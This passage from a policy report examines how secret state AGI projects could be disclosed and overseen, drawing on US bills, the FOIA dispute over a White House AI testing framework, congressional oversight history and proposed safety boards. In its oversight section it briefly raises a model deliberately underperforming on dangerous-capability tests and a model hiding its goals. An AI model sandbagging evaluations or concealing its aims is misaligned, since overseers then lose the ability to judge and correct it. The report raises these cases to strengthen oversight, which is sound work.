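| Council of Europe convention | Civilian work; national security is optional and defence is excluded | The same, when acting for a public authority | Depends on the measures its government chooses |
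| California's SB 53 | No, if federal | Yes, unless the duty strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No, if federal | Yes, if it meets the thresholds | Yes, if it meets the thresholds |
| US federal AI inventories | Civilian agencies only | Only through an agency's entry | No |
| US FOIA | Yes, with broad exemptions | Only records that an agency holds | Only records that an agency holds |
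| WTO subsidy notices | No | Sometimes | Usually, but only about the money |

Of these seven rules, only FOIA applies to a secret military project inside a US government department, and officials can respond to a request by classifying the records.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing companies' new AI models and decided not to publish it. The framework covers only models that companies plan to release, not a state's own projects. But the dispute over it shows what reasons officials give for secrecy and how well the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) works against them.

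The framework began with Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials first had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out a compulsory licence. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

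The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. A state-backed project could also easily fall outside the scheme. Review is tied to the 30 days before a planned release, so a company that built a model for one ministry and released it to nobody else would never face review.

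A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios noted that the order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. The official replied that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

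The administration argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. There is a good case for hiding the test itself, since adversaries could use it to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A Semafor columnist added that early access could help the government with cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. These reasons apply to test questions and results, but they are much weaker for the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can object.

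Critics included people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The article also reports a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy favoured the biggest laboratories (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

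Events that summer partly support Thierer's description. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an export-control order had shut down Anthropic's strongest models for 19 days, and that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations had early access to such models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

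### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. The first release came two weeks after the lawsuit and ran to 132 pages. Officials had redacted almost all of it, as images of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show.

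The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still refused to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the refusal, describing a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

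The framework is seven pages and is dated 31 July. Officials withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, and said that disclosing classified information could cause "grave damage to national security". They also used Exemption 5 to withhold a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 records were notices to AI laboratories about which trusted partners could use a model before its release. Officials withheld these under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, and said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

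The claim that the framework contains classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 permits this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it. Alternatively, only some passages may be secret. FOIA would then normally require the government to release the rest, but the government says it cannot separate any part for release.

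The government's use of Exemption 5 is also open to challenge, because the framework is a finished policy that officials have discussed with outside companies. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development, partly because officials had circulated it widely. That precedent would not defeat a valid claim under Exemption 1. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

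The executive order did not require anyone to publish the framework, so critics had to rely on a general law with broad exemptions. A disclosure statute should itself list the documents that officials must publish.

### Public thresholds with secret test methods

De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies can tell whether the rules apply to them without learning how officials test a product.

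For example, in October 2023 the Commerce Department set one threshold for AI chips at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so its maker can tell that exports to China need a licence. An equivalent rule for models might require a review of any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or can attack computer networks without human help. The NSA could publish those criteria while keeping its test questions secret.

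A public threshold also lets companies design products to stay just below it. After earlier chip rules limited the speed of connections between chips, Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which DeepSeek used. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in 2023. Models are also harder to classify than chips, because a developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, while a manufacturer can calculate a chip's score from its design. A public threshold therefore needs regular revision and works best alongside tests of ability.

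### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which supplies the text for one part of the draft (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day and lists no later action.

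The AI Incident Reporting Act has one sponsor, the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026). Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. That definition includes contractors and subsidised companies but probably not a federal department. The bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a contractor could argue that it need not report dangers from a department's lawful use of its model.

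Most of the reporting duties apply only to a "large" developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A government laboratory could spend $5 billion, earn nothing and fall outside this group even if the bill covered government bodies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also replace US state rules on the same subjects, including much of SB 53 and RAISE.

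The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers "any person or entity" that develops a sufficiently dangerous model. American courts usually assume that "person" does not include the federal government, and it is unclear whether "entity" does. A law meant to cover ministries should name them and define the contractors it covers by the work they do.

### Choosing what triggers the duty

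A compute trigger is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts. The site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days at 40% of its top speed. But as methods improve, developers can train capable models with less computing. The DeepSeek-V3 training run reached only a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse, because its regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A ministry that receives a finished model from a company might also escape the duty, because it did not train the model.

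A spending trigger suits a state project because the money usually has to come through a budget, and the trigger can apply before anyone buys a chip. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts money paid or owed regardless of how accountants classify it, so a state could not get below the limit by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. But the definition might miss chips that another agency lends to the project, or electricity that a state company supplies cheaply. A spending trigger would also miss a cheap project with a very capable model. For state-backed work, a drafter should drop the revenue test and count spending by every public body and contractor.

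A capability trigger tracks the danger most closely. It would cover efficient models and models that a ministry received from a company. The AI Incident Reporting Act takes this approach, giving the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set thresholds based on abilities such as aiding cyberattacks or weapons development. However, the duty arises only after someone has built and tested the model. The people running the tests may have a reason not to find the ability, and experts can disagree about the result.

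The three triggers fail in different cases, so a law could require a report when a project meets any one of them. This would create more paperwork for harmless projects, but a legislature could limit it by requiring a one-page notice at first and further reports only if the regulator asks. Receiving the weights of a model above the compute threshold should also trigger a notice.

### Deciding what to report and who receives it

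The public has a strong claim to know that a large project exists and roughly what it costs, because voters are paying for it. The risk of spying and sabotage is mainly a reason to leave addresses and suppliers out of the public notice.

Publishing details of a system's capabilities is riskier, because a detailed score on a hacking test could reveal which targets a state can attack. But withholding everything would prevent outside researchers from checking whether the system is safe. A useful compromise is to publish broad levels of ability and an edited safety case, and to give inspectors the complete results. The report on the system's purpose should include the rules on whom it obeys.

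Sending reports to only a few people reduces leaks but makes it easier for one party to ignore them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would send warnings to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. If one party controlled both chambers, it would hold eight of those ten posts. Including the senior minority member of each committee would add six people and give both parties equal numbers. The Act also exempts the reports from FOIA and mostly bars officials from using them to punish the developer. Both provisions encourage candour, but the FOIA exemption keeps the public uninformed.

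The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. That may work for companies, but the under secretary might hesitate to challenge a project that the President supports. Reports on a state project should also go to a body outside the executive branch, such as the legislature's auditor.

### Setting deadlines

The legislature needs to know that a project exists and what it will cost while it can still refuse to fund it, because it cannot recover money already spent on chips. Officials may object that early plans change and that an inaccurate notice could mislead people, but they can correct the notice later.

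Yearly reports are easy to produce but too infrequent to keep up with changes in capability. A site that trains a model in 90 days could finish four between reports. A very short deadline for reporting incidents helps others protect themselves but leads to incomplete or wrong reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days for a first report, require faster notice of imminent danger, and accept later corrections. Congress would be told of the most urgent cases within 48 hours. These deadlines are reasonable for state projects too, although an inspector who can help contain a stolen or uncontrolled model should be told within a day.

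### Granting exemptions and making them lapse

The EU's exclusion for defence applies automatically, which gives armed forces certainty and spares them from explaining secret work to a civilian regulator. But nobody has to decide whether secrecy is necessary in a particular case, so auditors have no record to examine later. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could redact their own published reports for reasons including national security and trade secrets. They know best which details are sensitive, but they also have an interest in hiding embarrassing ones.

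For a state project, the minister responsible could sign each exemption, identify what it covers and explain why disclosure would cause harm. A panel outside the ministry could then confirm or overturn the exemption. Ministers would object that judges and legislators lack the knowledge to assess a military risk, and that a wrong decision cannot be reversed once a secret is public. The panel could reduce the risk of a mistaken disclosure by delaying publication until the ministry has had a chance to appeal.

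Exemptions should also expire, as some already do under White House policy. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly violate its principles, and limits exceptions to one year. The agency head must personally report each exception to the White House within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits some emergency orders against dangerous models to 90 days unless officials make a fresh finding.

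With automatic expiry, officials may renew exemptions out of habit, or let one lapse by mistake and release information that is still dangerous. A law could address the second risk by releasing information in stages. Cleared legislators would get it when the exemption expired, and the public would get it 60 days later unless the panel approved a renewal. De Mooy proposes a public log of waivers, which would at least show how often officials renewed them.

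### A schedule for a $5 billion project

Suppose a ministry asks for $5 billion, which is within the range of the earlier cost estimate, to build a privately operated site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and run it for a year. The table shows one possible schedule, with suggested deadlines. Cleared inspectors are technical experts with legal access to the site and its records.

| When | Public | Legislature | Cleared inspectors | Foreign counterparts |
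|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before the ministry commits money | Existence, ministry, general purpose and cost to the nearest $1 billion | Full cost by year and agency, including borrowed staff and equipment | Draft contracts, chip orders and site plans | The public notice |
| Within 30 days of the site opening | Computing capacity to the nearest 50,000 H100-equivalents | Exact capacity, location and operating company | Chip serial numbers, power records and a site visit | The public figure, plus anything a treaty requires |
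| 30 days before a training run expected to pass 10^26 FLOP | Notice that a large run is planned | Purpose, intended users and rules on whom the model obeys | Training plan, data sources and safety tests | Notice of the run, if they give the same notice |
| Within 14 days of the main tests, and before the ministry uses the model | Broad levels of ability; an edited safety case follows within 60 days | Full findings, except details that would help an attacker | All results, training logs and supervised access to the model | The public summary and safety lessons |
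| Within 30 days of receiving another developer's model above the threshold | Notice that the project has received one | Supplier, cost and intended use | Contract, test results and supervised access | The public notice |
| After a serious incident | At once if people need to protect themselves, otherwise a summary within 30 days | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours, with logs | At once if the danger could cross borders |
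| Every three months | Number of exemptions and their expiry dates | Spending, changes of purpose and the reason for each exemption | Everything withheld from the other groups | The public figures |

None of these groups receives a copy of the weights. Inspectors test the model on the project's own machines, which avoids creating another copy that a spy could steal. The project also withholds its training methods and the layout of its defences from the public and foreign governments.

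Suppose the ministry plans to sign the main contract on 1 March 2027. The public and the legislature would get their first notice by 31 December 2026. If the 90-day training run began on 1 April 2028, inspectors would get the training plan by 2 March. The run would pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold around 29 April, so a law that required notice only after that point would leave inspectors uninformed for the first four weeks of training.

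Foreign governments would have little reason to trust these notices without inspections, but the notices would commit the state to figures that others could compare with satellite images. The notices might also give a rival a reason to build a bigger site. The schedule therefore requires advance notice of training runs only if the other side gives similar notice, but it requires urgent warnings in all cases.

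Fines would be a poor way to enforce these duties. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That might worry a company, but fining a ministry would only move public money from one part of the government to another. The legislature could instead release the $5 billion in stages and withhold each payment until the auditor confirms that the reports have arrived.

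Withholding payments would not affect a project that officials had hidden completely, because they would never request money for it under its own name. To cover such projects, the law could require every minister and agency head to sign a yearly statement listing all projects that meet a trigger, or stating that there are none. They would list secret projects in a classified annex. Making a false statement would be an offence, and investigators who later found an undeclared project could use the signed statement to identify who had denied it existed.

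## Overseeing a classified programme from inside the state

A signed statement in a classified annex is useful only if someone with clearance checks whether it is true. In the United States, this work falls to congressional committees, inspectors general, auditors, courts and employees who report wrongdoing. Congress passed most of the laws they rely on after 1974, so the Manhattan Project, the country's largest secret weapons project, was not subject to those laws.

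### How the Manhattan Project got its money

In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan to build an atomic bomb, with a budget of roughly $90 million for the first year. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion. The first money came from a wartime research office and from funds the President controlled. The War Department then paid for most of the work out of army appropriations with vague titles, such as "Expediting Production". Congress approved these appropriations without knowing that part of the money was for a bomb.

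By early 1944 the Manhattan Project needed too much money to draw from general accounts without raising awkward questions. On 18 February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told the House Speaker and the House majority and minority leaders about the project. In June officials told four senators, including both party leaders. All seven agreed to get the money through without debate. They were about 1% of the 531 members of Congress, and when they were told, the project's huge factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, were already under construction.

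Senator Harry Truman nearly found out about the Manhattan Project on his own. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war spending and could summon witnesses and documents. When he asked about the Hanford site in June 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a very important secret development. Truman said he needed to hear nothing more. A month later he told a friend in a letter that the plant would make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion, so Stimson had some reason to fear leaks. In March 1944 Truman asked to send one of his staff to Hanford. Stimson refused, and called him a nuisance in his diary. Truman got a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became President.

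Soviet intelligence was much better informed. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, about six weeks before its first test. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, had separately passed on information about the design.

The secrecy worked better against Germany and Japan, neither of which seems to have grasped the scale of the project. Stimson could still have told a few legislators in 1942 and given them a technical adviser, even if, as a defender could argue, all 531 would have leaked more than seven did. Representative Albert Engel pressed for details, and in the spring of 1945 he and four colleagues from the House Appropriations Committee visited Oak Ridge without the secret getting out.

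### The Constitution and the courts

The US Constitution forbids the government to spend money without an appropriation and requires it to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public spending "from time to time". No court has enforced this publication requirement against a secret budget, although it might seem to rule one out. A 1949 law lets the CIA receive money from other agencies' appropriations and its director account for some confidential spending just by signing a certificate.

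William Richardson, a taxpayer from Pennsylvania, sued to make the Treasury publish the CIA's spending. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that he could not bring the case, because the secrecy harmed him no more than any other taxpayer. The Court therefore never decided whether the secret budget broke the Constitution's Statement and Account Clause. The majority accepted that perhaps nobody could sue, and left the matter to Congress and the voters. In *Harrington v. Bush* (1977), a federal appeals court ruled that a member of Congress with a similar complaint could not sue either.

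The government can also keep evidence out of lawsuits by claiming that it contains state secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal without requiring a judge to read the report. The report became public about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

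Courts are more useful in criminal cases, because prosecutors can seize records and a 1980 law sets out how judges should handle classified evidence. But a prosecution usually begins after the money has gone, and the executive branch decides whether to bring it.

### What congressional committees can demand

The National Security Act requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant plans. Congress sets the permitted spending in a classified schedule that has the force of law. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, any senator may read the annex containing the Senate's version, subject to Senate rules.

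Agencies may hold back details to protect their sources and methods. In extraordinary cases, the President may inform only eight congressional leaders of a covert action, meaning an operation abroad in which the United States hides its role. Building an AI model is not in itself a covert action, so an intelligence agency should tell both full committees about an AGI project.

Officials have sometimes briefed fewer people than the law appears to require, and those they briefed could do little with the information. After 2001 the Bush administration told only a few legislators about a warrantless surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff.

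A military AI project would probably be a special access programme, which limits knowledge of the project to fewer people than its classification level normally would. The Pentagon must notify four congressional committees at least 30 days before starting one. By 1 March each year it must also report each programme's purpose, milestones, past spending and estimated total cost. The defence secretary can leave information out of the report, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

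These reports depend on honest information from subordinates. In April 1990 Cheney, then defence secretary, assured Congress that the Navy's secret A-12 attack aircraft was on track. Weeks later the contractors admitted that they could not build it for the agreed price, and he cancelled it in January 1991. A Navy inquiry found that people who knew about the problems had not passed the warnings to their superiors.

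Divided responsibilities create another gap. In August 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee, writing about space, complained of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programmes "that impede oversight". AI could easily have the same problem. If the NSA supplied the data for a model, the Pentagon bought the chips and the Department of Energy ran the site, each committee might see only a modest, ordinary project.

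### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general investigates a department from inside, with a legal right to read its records and demand documents from contractors. The defence secretary and the CIA director can each stop an investigation to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. Several such explanations about the same programme would be a warning sign.

An inspector general's independence depends on the President. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

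Christopher Fox, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, wants the law enforcement powers that his counterparts in cabinet departments already have. He told Congress in June that an inspector general with these powers could have found past intelligence abuses sooner and preserved the evidence, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). A House bill would give him these powers.

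The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, can examine most programmes, but it cannot audit money that the CIA director accounts for with only a signature, or sue for records of foreign intelligence work. Federal News Network, citing the text of the House bill, reports that intelligence agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014 and that only one has ever received a clean audit. The Pentagon failed all eight of its full audits between 2018 and 2025. When accounts are this poor, auditors cannot easily tell a hidden project from bad bookkeeping, and even a clean audit would not measure what an AI model can do.

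### Protecting people who report problems

An intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is rejected can approach the committees directly, but must first get instructions from the director on how to do so securely. The director can therefore delay a complaint by not replying. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let the employee go ahead if no instructions arrived within seven days.

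The procedure broke down in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and the administration released it under public pressure.

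The definition could also exclude the concerns that matter most in an AI project, because it covers serious problems in an intelligence activity but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If an engineer believed that a model was hiding its goals, for example, their superiors might call this a disagreement about acceptable risk.

Other laws protect many contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it may be impossible to prove that an AI danger is specific before it causes harm. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* supports a looser test, under which employees need only reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would help, but those laws leave out intelligence contractors, so Congress would have to extend the test to them. Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation can appeal to inspectors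 general but generally cannot sue.

### The invented CIA programme and the White House review

On 6 October 2026 David Rush, a former senior CIA official, pleaded guilty to a fraud that cost the government about $194 million. KJZZ's *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026) reports that he invented a highly classified programme to justify buying luxury property in Florida, and a separate secret activity to obtain gold bars. He falsely told colleagues and contractors that high-ranking officials had authorised the programme. A government contractor, expecting the government to repay it, sent about $145 million to a holding company on his instructions, according to Boston 25 News' *Former CIA official pleads guilty in case involving $40M in gold bars*.

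Rush had real authority, and the supposed secrecy gave people a reason not to ask whether his programme existed. A simple safeguard would be an office outside the chain of command where any contractor could check whether a secret programme was genuine. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency had uncovered the crimes through its own investigation and immediately told the FBI.

The stolen money was only about 0.25% of the national intelligence budget for 2026. The site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier cost estimate would need at least 24 times the stolen amount in its first year. It would also need many more people, so it would be harder to hide than Rush's scheme.

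The case sped up a White House review of the intelligence agencies' secret spending. Russell Vought, who heads the Office of Management and Budget, had set up a small team in early 2025 to look for misspent money. NBC News revealed the review in November, citing four people who knew about it. Two of them described the CIA as uncooperative, and one complained that its staff often came to meetings without answers to questions they had received in advance. A CIA spokesperson called the allegations "demonstrably false". Nobody has published the team's findings.

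The budget office's one strong power is its control over how agencies receive the money Congress has approved, but it cannot compel anyone to talk. In June its director, Vought, told a House panel that the office had nowhere near enough staff to oversee the proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget and could not know everything happening in the agencies (Shutt, 2026, *White House budget director advocates more funding for own agency*). It had about 500 employees and hoped to reach 675.

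The review may also have political aims, since Trump said he wanted Vought to "dismantle the deep state". It informs the President, not Congress, so this office would not stop a President who wanted to keep a project hidden.

### What Congress is trying to change

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) cited the Rush case when it approved its fiscal 2027 intelligence bill in July. The bill would ban hiding financial information from the committees because, according to text quoted by Federal News Network, a "significant" amount of intelligence money does not appear in the documents that agencies send to Congress to justify their budgets. It would also require a "full, complete, and accurate cost" for every national intelligence programme, project and activity. This would make a hidden AI project illegal, but the committee would still need someone to discover it.

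The Senate committee approved its own bill in May by 14 votes to 3, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The bill would require the director of national intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before agencies deploy it. This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at secret government AI. But the duty applies only to use, so an agency could spend months training a powerful model before the director had to report it.

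Congress passed the previous year's intelligence act as part of the annual defence act. In July 2026 the House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027, which includes a system for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon. The Senate had not begun debate because a vote to do so had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

US law already requires a Pentagon committee on advanced AI to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defence act on 18 December 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records. Section 1535 required the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop into AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and keep them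 under human control. Its members are senior Pentagon officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so it cannot provide an independent check. But its report will give legislators a good opportunity to ask whether the Pentagon already has an AGI project.

### Britain and China

The Intelligence and Security Committee is Britain's main overseer of secret work. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament; the Prime Minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. They can require information from the three main intelligence agencies, but a minister can withhold it on national security grounds, and they usually cannot examine an ongoing operation.

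The Prime Minister sees reports by Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee before publication and can remove sensitive passages. This also lets a government delay an embarrassing report. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and it appeared in July 2020, seven months after a general election.

The committee did not exist when ministers hid Chevaline, and it might not have covered a weapons project anyway, because it deals with intelligence and security. A secret AI weapon at the Ministry of Defence would fall mainly to the Commons Defence Committee, which has no routine access to secret material. British intelligence staff also lack the legal protection other employees have when they report wrongdoing. If they go to the press, they cannot argue in court that disclosure was in the public interest.

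China has auditors and investigators but no independent body that could check its leader. The National People's Congress approves a budget that reveals little about defence beyond a total. Xi Jinping chairs both the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and has its own auditors, and the Communist Party commission that directs state auditing. Chinese law bars courts from hearing lawsuits against acts of state in defence or foreign affairs.

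These internal checks do catch people. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation into Ding Wenwu, who ran the state's main investment fund for computer chips. In June 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption. Xi can therefore find out if officials have misused a secret AI project's money, but nobody has the power to question a project he wants.

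### Safety rules for a central AGI project

The American laws deal mainly with money and legality. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to oversee the technical danger if the US government brought AGI development under its direct control. The introduction promises four priorities but lists three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists. Seven safety features follow:

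- **Reporting:** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can formally dissent through a representative who keeps their identity secret.
- **Pauses:** Any worried member of the technical staff can halt a training run. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
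- **A board:** Civilian technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, must approve major steps.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team looks for flaws in the safety work, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
- **Intelligence and crisis planning:** A separate office follows rivals' progress and plans for emergencies, including theft of the weights and a coup by people inside the project.
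- **Verification research:** A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with international limits.
- **Limits on automated research:** The board approves how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up the work.

The board is the most important feature, because the project would need the board's consent to begin training its largest model, move to the next stage of training or use the model internally. At each of these points the staff would present a safety case, and approval would need more than a simple majority.

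Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an AGI board based partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and include at most three from one party. The Safety Board can only make recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

### Could overseers use these powers?

Legislators without technical training could check that a report arrived on time, ask how many employees had dissented and find out whether anyone had been punished for pausing a run. They could probably keep up with the reports too. OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, called for new tests every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in method. If it grew tenfold in a year, a rule requiring a report at each doubling would produce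 three reports, in addition to the regular ones.

Judging a safety case is much harder. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and a board without expertise would have to trust the project's explanation, as Rockefeller had to trust the officials who briefed him. Such a board might approve everything or, if nervous, block harmless work. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office have the necessary skills, and notes that few people understand both AI and auditing.

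The Commerce Department's testing unit and independent research groups could supply some experts, though a central project might hire many of them first. NSA staff already test companies' models under Executive Order 14409, but they answer to the same President as the project would.

Experts would also need computing power. If a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents reserved 1% of them for its overseers, they would have 1,000. Renting that many at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost $17.5 million to $26 million a year, more than the Commerce Department unit's whole budget. Because overseers would test the model on the project's own machines, a law should reserve part of the site for them and let them run tests without telling the developers which ones.

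Even this might not be enough once AI does most of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. A team of 20 inspectors would have to grow to 600 or check only a small sample. She therefore wants a firm limit on the speed-up.

The board would also need the courage to refuse approval. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so applying her rules strictly would probably delay AGI. A President who feared losing a race to China might replace the board rather than accept the delay. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a public reason. Congress could protect board members from dismissal by law, but courts might not uphold that protection.

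A board of experts with binding powers and its own computing would still be much better than briefing a few leaders. It would also make a secret coup harder, because people outside the chain of command would see the rules that set whom the systems obey. But if Congress cannot provide the board with experts and computing, it should not assume that the board's approval means a system is safe.

### Questions an overseer should ask

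An overseer should ask the project's leaders and its engineers these questions separately, because a difference between their answers may reveal more than either answer alone.

| Question | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which legislators know the programme exists, and when did they learn? | Officials told them only after signing the main contracts. |
| What has every agency and contractor spent on it? | Each agency knows its own share, and nobody has the total. |
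| Who outside the chain of command can confirm that it is genuine? | Nobody, because the programme is too secret. |
| What has the agency withheld from this committee, and who approved that? | No written record exists. |
| What can the strongest model do that the last report did not mention? | Only the project's leaders may answer. |
| Whom does the model obey if an order is illegal? | The developers have not settled this, or the rules are secret even from overseers. |
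| Can our experts choose their own tests and run them on the project's machines? | They can see only a summary of the project's results. |
| Who has objected on safety grounds, and what happened to them? | Nobody has ever objected, or those who did have lost their access. |
| Has anyone stopped an audit, investigation or complaint? | The agency cites national security but has sent Congress no explanation. |
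| Who can halt training tonight? | Only someone whose career depends on finishing it. |

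## Designing international verification

An oversight board can reassure only its own country, so states that want to limit AI together need ways to check on one another. The aim of their agreement determines what they have to check.

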